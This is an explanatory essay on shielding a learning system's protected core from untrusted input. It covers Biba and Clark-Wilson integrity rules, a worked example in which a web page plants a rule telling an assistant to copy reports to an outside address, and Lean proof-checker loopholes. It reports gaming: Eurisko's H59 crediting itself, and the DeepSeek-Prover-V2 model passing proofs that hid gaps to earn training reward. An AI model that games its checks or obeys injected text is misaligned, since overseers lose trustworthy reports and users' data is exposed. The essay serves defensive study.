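# Protecting the trusted core of a learning system from untrusted input

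## What is protected, and the integrity rules of the 1970s and 1980s

A learning system is a program whose behaviour changes with the data it takes in. A spam filter adjusts to the messages that users report, a rule learner adds clauses to its knowledge base, and an assistant built on a language model may write notes to itself and read them weeks later. Some of this data comes from people who want to corrupt the system. Designers therefore try to set apart a protected core of axioms, rules, weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) or stored facts that untrusted input must not be able to change. The rest of the system can go on learning. This separation is difficult because the same program usually reads the untrusted input and has permission to change the core.

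For a learning system with a trusted core, memory safety means that no untrusted input can change the core by any route. Programmers use the term more narrowly, to mean that code cannot read or write outside the memory that belongs to an object, or use that memory after it is released. Ordinary code in languages such as Rust and Java has this property. C does not enforce it, so an attacker can cause a buffer overflow, in which an overlong input spills into neighbouring memory and overwrites values that control the program.

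A system can have either kind of safety without the other. An assistant written entirely in Rust can copy a sentence from a hostile web page into its own rule file without any stray memory access. A buffer overflow in the server that holds a model's weights can give an attacker access to them, however carefully the owners vet their training data. The two problems have a common root. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups the buffer overflow with SQL injection (database commands typed into a form field) and prompt injection (text in material a language model reads that the model treats as an instruction). In each case, one channel carries both control and data, with no structural boundary between them. Engineers fixed the older problems by adding that boundary. A parameterised database query, for instance,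 fixes the structure of the command before any user input enters it. Natural language has no grammar that would let a parser do the same, and Narisetty and colleagues list the fix for prompt injection as an open problem.

A write path is any route by which input can change stored state. Each kind of core has several, and most of them exist for good reasons.

| Protected core | Example | Write paths |
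|---|---|---|
| Axioms | The starting clauses of a rule learner; the base of a proof checker | Clauses that the learner adds or revises; imported libraries; edits to the source file |
| Rules | An assistant's standing instructions; a policy file that limits its tools | File writes by the assistant or its tools; changes to permissions or to the file's location; software updates |
| Weights | The parameters of a trained network | Training on outside data; merging in an adapter (a small set of trained weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed); replacement of the model file; hardware faults that flip stored bits |
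| Stored facts | A knowledge base; an agent's long-term notes | Notes written after reading outside material; summaries of conversations; messages from other agents; direct edits to the database |

The table omits prompt injections that only change the model's answers within one conversation, because they change no stored state. The rule text remains intact, but the model does not follow it. An injection becomes a write once the model has a tool that can save something. A guarantee about the stored core covers only whether the rules stay intact, so the system can still fail to follow them.

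### Integrity, secrecy and tamper evidence

In the early 1970s, computer security mostly meant secrecy, because the customer was the military, which feared leaks. Kenneth Biba argued in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, that integrity should be treated separately. Data has integrity if only those entitled to change it have done so, and only in permitted ways. Biba's example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many routine programs need to read it, so it cannot be secret, but logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to alter it. A single security level cannot let everyone read the data and almost no one write to it, so he concluded that integrity needs its own labels and rules. The weights of an openly published model are like the route table in this respect. Anyone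 may download them, but the owner still cares a great deal about who can change the copy in service.

Under Biba's definition, a subsystem has integrity if it keeps to a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not that code is good. A core full of bad rules can therefore have perfect integrity, so someone outside the system has to have judged the starting state sound. Every technique for protecting a core has this limitation.

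Three cryptographic tools let an owner detect changes to stored data. One is the digest, a short fixed-length value (32 bytes in the widely used SHA-256 function) computed from a file of any size. If one bit of the file changes, so does the digest, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. To check a file, a program recomputes the digest and compares it with the one on record. An attacker who can also rewrite the recorded digest can make a changed file pass this check.

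A signature deals with that weakness. The owner signs the digest with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify that the owner signed that exact digest. The owner now has to guard one private key instead of a long list of digests, and users have to be sure they have the right public key.

A hash tree, which Ralph Merkle described in 1979, lets a program check part of a very large file without reading the rest. The program splits the file into blocks and computes a digest for each, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on up to a single value at the root. To verify one block out of 1,024, it needs only that block, the trusted root and ten intermediate digests.

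All of this is tamper evidence. It reveals changes that bypassed the authorised route, but not bad content that arrived through it. If an owner trains on poisoned data (data that an attacker planted to make the system later behave as they wish) and then signs the result, the poisoned weights have a valid signature. An old version with a known flaw also still verifies, unless the check includes the version number. To prevent a bad write, the system needs a mechanism between the writer and the data that can block it.

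### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the findings of a panel of experts that the US Air Force had asked how people with different clearances could share one computer. The panel was concerned about malicious users, who have legitimate access and write programs to seize control of the machine. The operating systems on the market had controls meant to contain accidents, and "tiger teams" hired to break into them had always succeeded. The panel thought such tests could reveal flaws, but that a failed attack would leave the system's security unknown. It was equally sceptical about adding security to a finished system.

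The panel's answer was to check every reference that any program makes to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user behind it may do. One can picture the list as a matrix. Each row stands for a subject (an active entity such as a user or a running program), each column for an object (a file, a device, another program), and each cell holds the permitted kinds of access. The mechanism that performs the check is the reference monitor, and Anderson set three requirements for it:

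1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must always be invoked.
3. It must be small enough that analysis and testing can be complete.

The second requirement, that the check always runs, has a consequence that designers still overlook. If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements. This is the idea of a trusted base, the set of components whose failure would break the guarantee no matter what the other components do. The size limit exists because nobody can certify a mechanism without examining all of it.

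Anderson applied the requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a simple reference monitor. But programs called the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the confinement switched off, so the machine did not always invoke the check. If the supervisor is counted as part of the monitor, the monitor runs to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. The machine also failed the requirement to resist tampering, since several break-in exercises had already succeeded.

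Training a language model to refuse bad requests, a popular idea for making it guard its own rules, fails the same test. The check would be in billions of weights that nobody can analyse completely, and the attacker's text passes through those same weights. A small conventional program outside the model that inspects each file write before it takes effect has a chance of meeting the requirements.

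The panel acknowledged that the concept assumes the system knows who each user is, someone has locked the machine room and protected the communication lines, and the hardware works. It judged that hardware faults had little effect on security apart from a few isolated incidents, but attackers have since learned to cause such faults on purpose. The monitor also has no policy of its own and enforces whatever access list it is given. Biba asked what that list should contain to protect the core from corruption.

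### Biba's levels

Biba distinguished direct from indirect sabotage. In direct sabotage, a malicious program writes to the protected object. In indirect sabotage, it supplies data or code that a trusted program later uses, and the trusted program does the damage. He compared the two to attacking a person with a knife and poisoning their food. Ordinary file permissions protect against direct sabotage, but most attacks on learning systems are indirect. The attacker never touches the weights or the rule file, and relies on the system's own training process or assistant to make the change.

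The model deals with both by giving each subject *s* and object *o* an integrity level, *il*(*s*) or *il*(*o*), from an ordered set. Biba proposed grades that mirror the military secrecy grades, each set by how much damage an unauthorised change could do. He added compartments for separate fields such as logistics or budgeting, so two levels can be incomparable, in which case a subject at one level may not write to an object at the other. Two levels, High and Low, are usually enough to follow the argument.

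The strict integrity policy has three rules:

- *s* may observe *o* only if *il*(*s*) ≤ *il*(*o*). (No reading from below.)
- *s* may modify *o* only if *il*(*o*) ≤ *il*(*s*). (No writing above.)
- *s*₁ may invoke *s*₂ only if *il*(*s*₂) ≤ *il*(*s*₁). (No calling on a more trusted program to do the work.)

Running a program counts as observing it, since the processor has to read the instructions. A High subject therefore cannot run Low code.

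The rules imply that information cannot move to a higher integrity level, no matter how many programs handle it on the way. Suppose information travels from object *o*₁ through subject *s*₁ to object *o*₂, from there through *s*₂ to *o*₃, and so on. At each step the subject has read one object and written the next, so the first two rules give *il*(*o*ᵢ₊₁) ≤ *il*(*s*ᵢ) ≤ *il*(*o*ᵢ). Combining these inequalities shows that the last object's level is never higher than the first's. A permission list on the core alone does not guarantee this, because it does not restrict where an authorised writer gets its material.

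The low-water-mark policy reaches the same theorem by another road. It permits every read and demotes the reader. After *s* observes *o*, the level of *s* becomes

*il*′(*s*) = min{*il*(*s*), *il*(*o*)}

and the rules on modifying and invoking stay as before. A subject that has read Low data is Low from then on and can write only Low objects. In the MITRE report Biba conceded that this has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. The level can only fall, so a program may shut itself out of files that it needs, simply by reading something, and the only recovery is to restart it.

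Biba also described weaker variants. One lets a demoted subject keep writing but lowers the level of whatever it writes to. This makes bad changes apparent afterwards but does not prevent them, and careless use can lower every subject and object to the lowest level present. An audit version enforces nothing but maintains a "corruption level" for each object, the lowest level of any information that could have gone into it. The ring policy fixes all levels and forbids subjects from writing to objects above their own level, but lets them read everything. It blocks direct tampering but does not protect a trusted subject from harmful input that it reads. Windows Vista later shipped something close to this policy. Its web browser ran at a low level by default and could not alter system files, but more trusted programs could still open what the browser had saved.

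The choice between these policies depends on how far the subject reading the data can be trusted, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. The ring policy assumes that subjects process their inputs correctly and ensure that what they write is sound. The low-water-mark and strict policies assume that a subject may become contaminated by what it reads. The ring assumption may be fair for a payroll program with a tight input format. But Narisetty and colleagues interpret the measurements as showing that current language models do not keep a usable separation between instructions and data, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably creates one. If they are right, the ring assumption fails for language models. A model that has read a hostile page must then be treated as contaminated, which rules out the ring policy for any model that can write to its own core.

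Biba recommended strict integrity for the Air Force system, arguing that it gives the strongest practicable protection and that a simple rule applied everywhere is the easiest to certify. He expected some installations to find it too cumbersome and suggested the ring policy for them. He also admitted that integrity levels give almost no protection against honest mistakes, since a High program with a bug is still allowed to damage High data.

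Protecting a file also requires protecting the directories that lead to it. An attacker who cannot edit the rule file but can edit the directory that lists it can point the file's name at another file. Biba therefore required each directory to have an integrity level at least as high as that of everything inside it, so levels never rise from the root of the file system to its leaves. Directory access also affects permissions. On Multics, the operating system for which Biba was writing, anyone who could modify a directory could also change the access lists of the files in it, and so gain access to anything further down the tree. An assistant that is not allowed to edit its rules, but is allowed to edit the configuration setting that names the rule file, has the same weakness.

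### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

Ten years later, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney objected that the military models missed what businesses mean by integrity. Their paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), started from bookkeeping. Companies worry less about spies than about fraud and error. To guard against these, they have long required every change to the ledger to follow a set procedure that keeps the books in balance, and have not let any one person control a transaction from beginning to end.

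The Clark-Wilson model divides data into constrained items, whose integrity matters, and unconstrained items, which include whatever a user types at a keyboard. A verification procedure checks that the constrained items are in a valid state, for instance that the accounts add up. A transformation procedure is a program that someone has examined and certified to take the constrained items from one valid state to another. The system allows only certified transformation procedures to change constrained items, and each procedure may change only the items its certificate covers.

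Permissions take the form of triples that link a user, a procedure and a set of data items. Permission to run "enter invoice" on the purchase ledger does not allow a clerk to open the ledger in a text editor or run "approve payment" on it. The triples must maintain separation of duty, so that the person who orders the goods is not the one who authorises the payment. The same principle bars whoever certifies a procedure from running it. Each procedure must also write enough to an append-only log for an auditor to reconstruct what happened.

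The rule that matters most for learning systems governs untrusted input. A transformation procedure that accepts unconstrained data must be certified to perform a valid transformation or do nothing, for any possible input. The procedure either upgrades the input to constrained data or rejects it.

The paper quickly prompted a meeting, held at Bentley College in Massachusetts in October 1987 and recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The sponsors included professional computing societies and the US government's computer security centre.

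Biba's rules need only a label on each object, and a machine can apply them without understanding the data. Clark and Wilson's model is more demanding because a person has to read each procedure and be satisfied that it behaves correctly on every input. If that person is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Unlike Biba's levels, however, the model can limit what even a fully trusted user does to the core, and it gives outside information a legitimate way in.

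### An assistant reads a web page

Suppose an assistant runs at High, and its rule file and the directory holding that file are also High. A user asks it to summarize a web page, which is Low. The page's text includes a sentence telling assistants to add a rule that they must always send a copy of any report to an outside address. The model treats the sentence as an instruction and tries to edit its rule file.

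| Policy | Reading the page | Editing the rule file | Cost, or what stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | Monitor refuses: High ≤ Low is false | Monitor would allow it, but the page never reached the assistant | The assistant cannot use the web |
| Low-water mark | Monitor allows it and the assistant drops to Low | Monitor refuses: High ≤ Low is false | The assistant stays Low until someone restarts it |
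| Low-water mark for objects | Monitor allows it and the assistant drops to Low | Monitor allows it and the rule file drops to Low | The bad rule is in place, with a label that betrays it |
| Ring | Monitor allows it and the assistant stays High | Monitor allows it: High ≤ High | The bad rule is in place and looks trustworthy |
| Clark and Wilson | Monitor allows it; the page is unconstrained data | Only a certified procedure can make the change, and it upgrades the request or rejects it | Everything depends on the certification |

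Under strict integrity, the designer might add a second assistant at Low to do the browsing. It can read the page and write a summary, but the summary is also Low, so the High assistant may not open it. The theorem about chains rules out this kind of relay.

The low-water mark seems to offer the best trade-off in the table. The user gets the summary and the rule file stays unchanged, but the assistant is now Low, so in the next task it cannot save anything to a High file, including things the user asked for in good faith. Narisetty and colleagues apply this form of Biba to language-model agents, so that reading untrusted data lowers the agent and a lowered agent may not authorise a high-integrity action. Information-flow control for language models, which labels data by trust and tracks whatever derives from it, grew from the same rule.

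Suppose that one in twenty of the items an assistant reads is Low, at random. The chance that the assistant is still High after fourteen reads is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 per cent. After fifty reads it is about 8 per cent. Real assistants would become Low sooner, because very little of what they read is High. In the threat model that Narisetty and colleagues call standard, only the developer's instructions and the user's direct input count as trusted. Web pages, emails, file contents, tool results, the outputs of other agents and the assistant's saved memory are all untrusted.

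A restart returns the assistant to High, which is legitimate as long as the restart discards everything the assistant took in. For a language model, that means the whole text of the conversation. But a learning system is meant to carry something over. The demoted assistant can keep its notes only in Low files, so when the restarted assistant opens them the next day, it drops to Low at once. If the designer makes an exception and lets it read the notes without dropping, the page's sentence may come back in the assistant's own words, with no record of its origin. This is laundering, a transformation that hides the untrusted origin of data without anyone having checked the data. On its own, the low-water mark eventually produces a clean core that nobody can update, surrounded by a working system in which everything is Low.

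Shan (2016), in *Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control for Protecting OS from Network Attacks*, recounts that between 2000 and 2003 he and his colleagues built a secure operating system that included Biba's model, and found it incompatible with application software and complicated to administer. He then designed a scheme that marks any process in contact with an unprotected network connection and passes the mark along. He found that if every file operation passed on the mark, the number of marked processes and files would become very large, and an intruder could deliberately increase it. He therefore let the mark spread through network connections, messages between processes, and executable files, but not through ordinary documents. The scheme also bars marked processes from writing to important configuration files.

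That shortcut works only if documents, unlike programs, cannot make a computer act. Any text file a language model opens may steer its actions, so a designer who exempts documents from tracking will miss attacks that arrive in them. The ban on writes to important configuration files is still useful, because it does not depend on what kind of file carried the contamination.

### Endorsement

The solution is endorsement, an authorised step that raises the trust level of data that arrived untrusted. Clark and Wilson's upgrade-or-reject rule is one form. Bolshakov and Reshetova (2007), in *FreeBSD Mandatory Access Control Usage for Implementing Enterprise Security Policies*, work through another, using the version of Biba's model that comes with the FreeBSD operating system. Their example is a company of six. John, at the top, works at level 10 and must not base decisions on unchecked reports.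 Mary, in sales, works at level 2. Under the plain policy, John can never read anything Mary writes, which is impractical for a company.

Jane, her manager, is the trusted intermediary. She normally works at level 5, and the system lets her move between 2 and 10. Mary puts her report in an exchange folder. Jane opens a session at level 2, copies the report and checks it for mistakes and forged figures. If she is satisfied, she relabels the file as level 10, raises her own level to 10 and moves the file into a folder that John can read. Bolshakov and Reshetova point out that they could also have given John a range of levels, so that he could step down and read the report himself. They decided against it so that nothing unchecked reaches him.

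Raising the report's label from 2 to 10 doesn't change its text. The endorsement consists entirely of Jane's judgement, and Biba's rules cannot distinguish a careful reading from approval without reading. Jane is now part of the trusted base, and so is the program that lets her change labels. Every endorser is trusted in the same way. Each is also a deliberate exception to the theorem about chains, because it has to read Low data and write High data, which the strict policy and the low-water mark both forbid. A designer who wants the theorem to retain some value will keep these exceptions few and simple.

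How simple the procedure can be depends on what it may let through. If outside input can change only a number from 1 to 100 in the assistant's rule file, such as the maximum number of lines in a summary, a programmer can write a procedure that accepts those hundred values and rejects everything else. A reviewer can then certify it for every possible input, as Clark and Wilson demand. But if outside input can propose a new rule in English, no one can enumerate the possible sentences, and a second language model set to judge them would be open to the same manipulation as the first. A free-text change to the core should therefore be blocked unless it goes through a person in Jane's position. This restricts what such a system can learn by itself, and the rules of the 1970s and 1980s offer no way around it.

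Endorsement can also happen by accident. The labelling schemes usually treat whatever the user types as trusted, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that a user may be tricked into pasting in hostile text. Pasting raises the text to the user's level although nobody has checked it, and the monitor then applies its rules correctly to a wrong label. Biba had attached the same condition to his theorem in the MITRE report, that strict integrity protects the core only to the extent that someone outside the system has assigned the levels properly.

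## Protected axioms in rule-learning programs and proof checkers

The integrity rules of Biba and of Clark and Wilson assume that people write a system's programs and that the programs then stay the same. A Clark-Wilson certificate, for instance, covers only the code that the certifier read. A program that learns by rewriting its own rules breaks this assumption. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University ran into this problem in the early 1980s, even though nobody was attacking his program.

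### Eurisko

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that searched for new concepts and new heuristics in fields ranging from set theory to chip design. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as trying to generalise any operator that has often worked. Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same format as the concepts they worked on, as records with named fields, so one heuristic could create, edit or delete another. Each record had a worth between 0 and 1,000 based on how useful it had been, and Eurisko generally gave priority to rules of higher worth.

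One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat could not at first see why, so he monitored it and found that whenever a new conjecture received a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko stored credit as ordinary data. In a run log that Lenat (1981) saved, the note "CreditTo H7" appears in a task's description, next to the reasons for doing the task.

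Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

His account is short and includes neither measurements nor a list of failed safeguards, but the argument holds without them. If the rules can edit a check that limits what they may do, they can change the limit. Adding a second check to protect the first doesn't help if the rules can edit that one too. At some point there has to be a check that the rules cannot edit, which is Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. Anderson had malicious users in mind, whereas Eurisko's safeguards had to withstand a search that kept whatever scored well. Such a search may find a way to raise the score without doing the work, even if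 no one intends harm.

Locking the code is not enough either if that code calculates each rule's worth from a list of discoverers that any rule can edit. H59 can then raise its own worth by editing the list. To prevent this, the locked code has to keep its own record of which rule produced each conjecture.

Lenat originally stored the control loop, which chose the next topic, task and rule, in editable form so that Eurisko could improve it. He reported that the program's attempts to modify this code "always resulted in bugs", and blamed its poor grasp of programming and of learning. Its edits to the rest of its code were not much better. When it replaced a Lisp equality test with a faster and stricter one throughout its own program, most of the changes introduced bugs and a few were improvements. Eurisko therefore lost very little by having its control code locked, though a program that was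 good at rewriting itself would lose more.

The meta-level did not protect the learned heuristics from each other. One heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted. Lenat also acted as an endorser. While Eurisko was designing fleets for a naval war game, he reviewed its results about every twelve hours of machine time and removed heuristics he thought invalid.

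### Theorems that only the kernel can make

Eurisko depended on Lenat's judgement because it had no way to distinguish a good heuristic from a bad one. Mathematical proofs are easier to check, since each step either follows a rule of inference or doesn't. Robin Milner and his colleagues relied on this in LCF, a proof checker they began at Stanford in the early 1970s and redesigned at Edinburgh later in the decade.

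Users of a proof checker want to write search programs that fill in the tedious steps, but these programs are long and often wrong. In Edinburgh LCF, anyone could write one without anybody having to trust it. LCF makes theorems an abstract type, a type of data that any code may hold and pass around but only one module, the kernel, can create. The rest of the program can get theorems from the kernel only through the axioms and the rules of inference. *Computational Logic* (Paulson, 2017) covers LCF and Isabelle, a later proof assistant built the same way.

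Here is a kernel with one axiom scheme and one rule, modus ponens, which derives B from "A implies B" and A:

```
module Kernel
    hidden constructor Thm(formula)

    axiom_K(A, B):                  -- for any formulas A and B
        return Thm( A → (B → A) )

    modus_ponens(t1, t2):
        if t1 is Thm(A → B) and t2 is Thm(A):  return Thm(B)
        otherwise:                             fail

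    statement(t):  return the formula inside t
```

An untrusted search program can now do the following:

```
t1 = axiom_K(p, q)              -- p → (q → p)
t2 = axiom_K(statement(t1), r)  -- (p → (q → p)) → (r → (p → (q → p)))
t3 = modus_ponens(t2, t1)       -- r → (p → (q → p)), a new theorem

f1 = Thm(q)                     -- rejected: the constructor is hidden
f2 = modus_ponens(t1, q)        -- rejected: q is a formula, not a theorem
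f3 = modus_ponens(t1, t1)       -- fails: t1 needs the theorem p
```

The last three lines try to forge theorems. The compiler rejects `f1` and `f2`, and `f3` fails when it runs. Every theorem in the program must have come from `axiom_K` or from `modus_ponens` applied to earlier theorems, so it has a proof from the axioms. The search program can therefore be buggy, hostile or a neural network, and at worst it will waste time without finding a proof.

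In Clark and Wilson's terms, the kernel is a certified procedure that takes any possible input and either upgrades it to trusted data or rejects it. A reviewer can certify the kernel because modus ponens only compares symbols, regardless of their meaning. The kernel can therefore accept new theorems from anyone.

The guarantee depends on the programming language. If the search program could write to arbitrary memory, as it could in C, it could construct a theorem without calling the kernel. Protecting the axioms therefore requires a memory-safe language, and the compiler and runtime are part of the trusted base.

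### Added axioms

A kernel guarantees that a theorem follows from the axioms in force. If someone adds a false axiom, the kernel will derive false theorems from it without making an error. This limitation matters more now that language models write proofs, mostly for Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. Lean's search code builds a complete proof object, which a small kernel then checks. Lean stores the object, so another program can check it later.

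Lean users can leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean turns into an axiom called `sorryAx` that can prove anything. The editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it, even if it relies on an earlier theorem with a gap. The command `#print axioms` reveals such gaps by listing every axiom a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the list for a sound result should contain only three standard axioms: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The list also shows whether a proof relies on compiled code for a calculation, because such a proof adds the compiler to the trusted base.

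One prover, the language model DeepSeek-Prover-V2, is known to have exploited a gap of this kind. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let the search command `apply?` report success while leaving a `sorry` in the proof without warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) counts at least three of the model's published proofs that passed this way.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, then audited the axioms of every proof that the model's 7-billion-parameter version got through the compiler. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, they found false successes that had also passed a text search for the word "sorry". With 32 attempts per problem, the audit removed 4 proofs when the model wrote whole proofs independently and 11 when a tree search guided it. With 128 attempts, it removed 8 and 19. Vamshi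 and Yang do not attribute the difference to the tree search. Eleven false successes could easily change a ranking, since a different prover in the same study, also with 32 attempts, solved only 18 of 659 problems independently and 26 with the search.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2's developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding proofs that Lean accepted. As with H59, the search found an easier way to earn credit. Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward", but one documented case can't establish that. The risk to a learning system is still clear, because some developers add accepted proofs to the next round of training data. The checker then controls which proofs can change the model's weights, so an invalid proof that it accepts changes them too.

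### Misstated theorems

A correct proof can also establish something other than what its reader thinks. In a two-line example, *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) redefines the plus sign on natural numbers to mean multiplication, then proves "1 + 0 = 0", which is true under that definition. The official tools of the time accepted the proof, its axiom list contained nothing suspect, and Lean displayed the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

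Honest mistakes have a similar effect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five Lean benchmarks and their variants, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they had a mechanical certificate that the problem was defective, such as a counterexample or a proof that its assumptions could not all be satisfied. Several variants share problems, so the counts include duplicates and are not an error rate. Many of the warnings concern Lean's arithmetic, where subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero (2 − 3 = 0) and dividing by zero gives zero.

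The remedy is to keep the statement away from whoever writes the proof. Lean's *Comparator* is a tool built on this principle. The user writes the theorem in a trusted challenge file, and the prover supplies a solution file. The tool then works in stages:

1. It compiles both files in a sandbox, so that code in the solution cannot tamper with the machine or the challenge.
2. It exports the results to a plain format.
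3. It confirms that the theorem, and every definition the theorem uses, is the same in both files.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, through an independent checker.

Rute's trick fails at stage 3 because the solution defines the plus sign differently from the challenge. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a similar defence inside a training loop. Its developers compare the structure of each proof file with that of the original problem, and they catalogued nine ways a prover had cheated.

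The user still has to state the problem correctly. Suppose a challenge asks the prover to define a proposition S and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to S. The user hopes S will be "true" or "false", but the prover can define S as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator's developers warn that any challenge that leaves a definition to the prover needs a further check, possibly by a person. The Lean Language Reference recommends Comparator for any proof that may be malicious, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

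### Kernel bugs

Kernels are small but still contain errors. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs (errors that let a checker accept a false theorem) in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Lean had a cluster of them in the summer of 2026, several of which people found with the help of language models.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a machine-checked "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check in its handling of one complicated kind of data type. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from the Lean developers' postmortem. Users would not have hit the bug by accident, because the part of Lean that reads ordinary source files catches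 the faulty definition. Exploiting it takes a program that passes the definition directly to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reported a minimal version on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

Independent checkers are supposed to catch this. Lean (2026) lists several, including lean4lean and nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. In the Collatz case, nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but a version one week out of date had a different one. Kumar's proof was built so that this old version would accept the expression that the kernel never inspected. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

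The other checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because Carneiro had ported its handling of these data types from there. He wrote the checker, described in *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), in Lean so that he could prove parts of it correct. It can check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, with 20 to 50 per cent more running time than the kernel. A second checker adds protection only where it was developed independently of the first. Even then, it protects less well against a search than against accidents. Two unrelated bugs will rarely affect the same proof written in good faith, but a program that can test its proofs against both checkers can search for one that triggers both bugs.

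Comparator did not stop the Collatz bug when it used Lean's kernel alone, but it did stop some others. One was a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found while working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the developers fixed on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting it required hostile code in the same process as the kernel, which Comparator prevents. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from August, lists several more soundness fixes. Two of the bugs, including the Collatz one, could get past Comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker.

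A clean axiom list does not prove that the kernel worked. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026) is a vulnerability record for a flaw that yields a proof of "false" with no axioms, and any statement follows from "false".

Errors outside the kernel can matter as much as errors inside it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed Lean's blue check marks next to a nonsense proof of the theorem. The security firm had found the flaw that allowed this while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The flaw was in a low-level function that extracts parts of strings, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

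The bugs had specific causes and the developers could fix them, so they don't make the LCF design a failure. But the design removes the need to trust the search program only if the trusted base is free of errors, and language models have made those errors easier to find.

### Beliefs that input cannot overturn

A kernel only derives consequences from its axioms, but a knowledge base also has to take in facts about the world, some of which conflict with what it already contains. The standard theory of how to change beliefs in such cases is AGM, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985.

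AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences *K* that contains everything that follows from it. Revising *K* by a new sentence α gives a new set, *K* ∗ α. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) sets out the postulates that a revision must satisfy. Two of them determine what happens to a protected belief:

- Success: α is in *K* ∗ α.
- Consistency: if α is consistent, so is *K* ∗ α.

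If *c* is any belief that is not a logical truth, the input "not *c*" is consistent, so by Success the agent must accept it, and by Consistency the agent must give up *c*. AGM therefore cannot protect any belief about the world. New input overrides whatever beliefs it contradicts, which is reasonable if all input comes from a reliable observer but dangerous if some of it comes from an attacker.

In *Screened Revision* (1997), Makinson dropped the Success postulate and gave the agent a core of protected sentences. If the input contradicts the core, the agent ignores it. Otherwise the agent accepts it and gives up beliefs outside the core as needed to stay consistent. Hansson, Fermé, Cantwell and Falappa generalised the idea in *Credibility Limited Revision* (2001). Their agent has a set of credible sentences, revises normally by anything in that set, and ignores the rest. They replaced Success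 with a weaker postulate, relative success, which requires the agent either to accept the input or to keep exactly the beliefs it had.

Suppose an assistant handles a company's payments. Let *o* stand for "Brann is an outside firm" and *s* for "payments to Brann need a second signature". The company's rule is *o* → *s*. The assistant believes the rule and *o*, so it also believes *s*. The table compares AGM with screened revision for two choices of core.

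| Incoming message | AGM | Screened, core is *o* → *s* | Screened, core is *o* → *s* and *o* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brann is an outside firm, but payments to it need no second signature" | Accepts; loses the rule | Refuses | Refuses |
| "Payments to Brann need no second signature" | Accepts; loses the rule or *o* | Accepts; keeps the rule and loses *o* | Refuses |
| "Brann is not an outside firm" | Accepts; loses *o* | Accepts; loses *o* | Refuses, even if the company has just bought Brann |

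The second message is the dangerous one because it does not contradict the core when the core contains only the rule. Both can be true if Brann is not an outside firm. The assistant therefore accepts the message, concludes that Brann must be part of the company, and pays on one signature. As with Rute's plus sign, the attack changes what the protected text applies to without changing the text itself.

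Possible worlds help explain why this happens. *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) describes a version of credibility-limited revision in which the agent has a set of credible worlds that includes every world compatible with its current beliefs. The agent accepts an input if the input is true in at least one credible world. With *o* and *s* there are four worlds, and the rule excludes only the one where *o* is true and *s* is false. The message "not *s*" is also true in the world where both are false. Because that world is credible, the agent accepts the message and comes to believe that both *o* and *s* are false.

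Such an agent must therefore accept any input consistent with what it already believes. Suppose a forged letter gives a new bank account for Brann, and the assistant has no belief about Brann's account. The letter is consistent with the assistant's beliefs, so the assistant believes it. The core doesn't protect against most lies, because they don't contradict anything in it.

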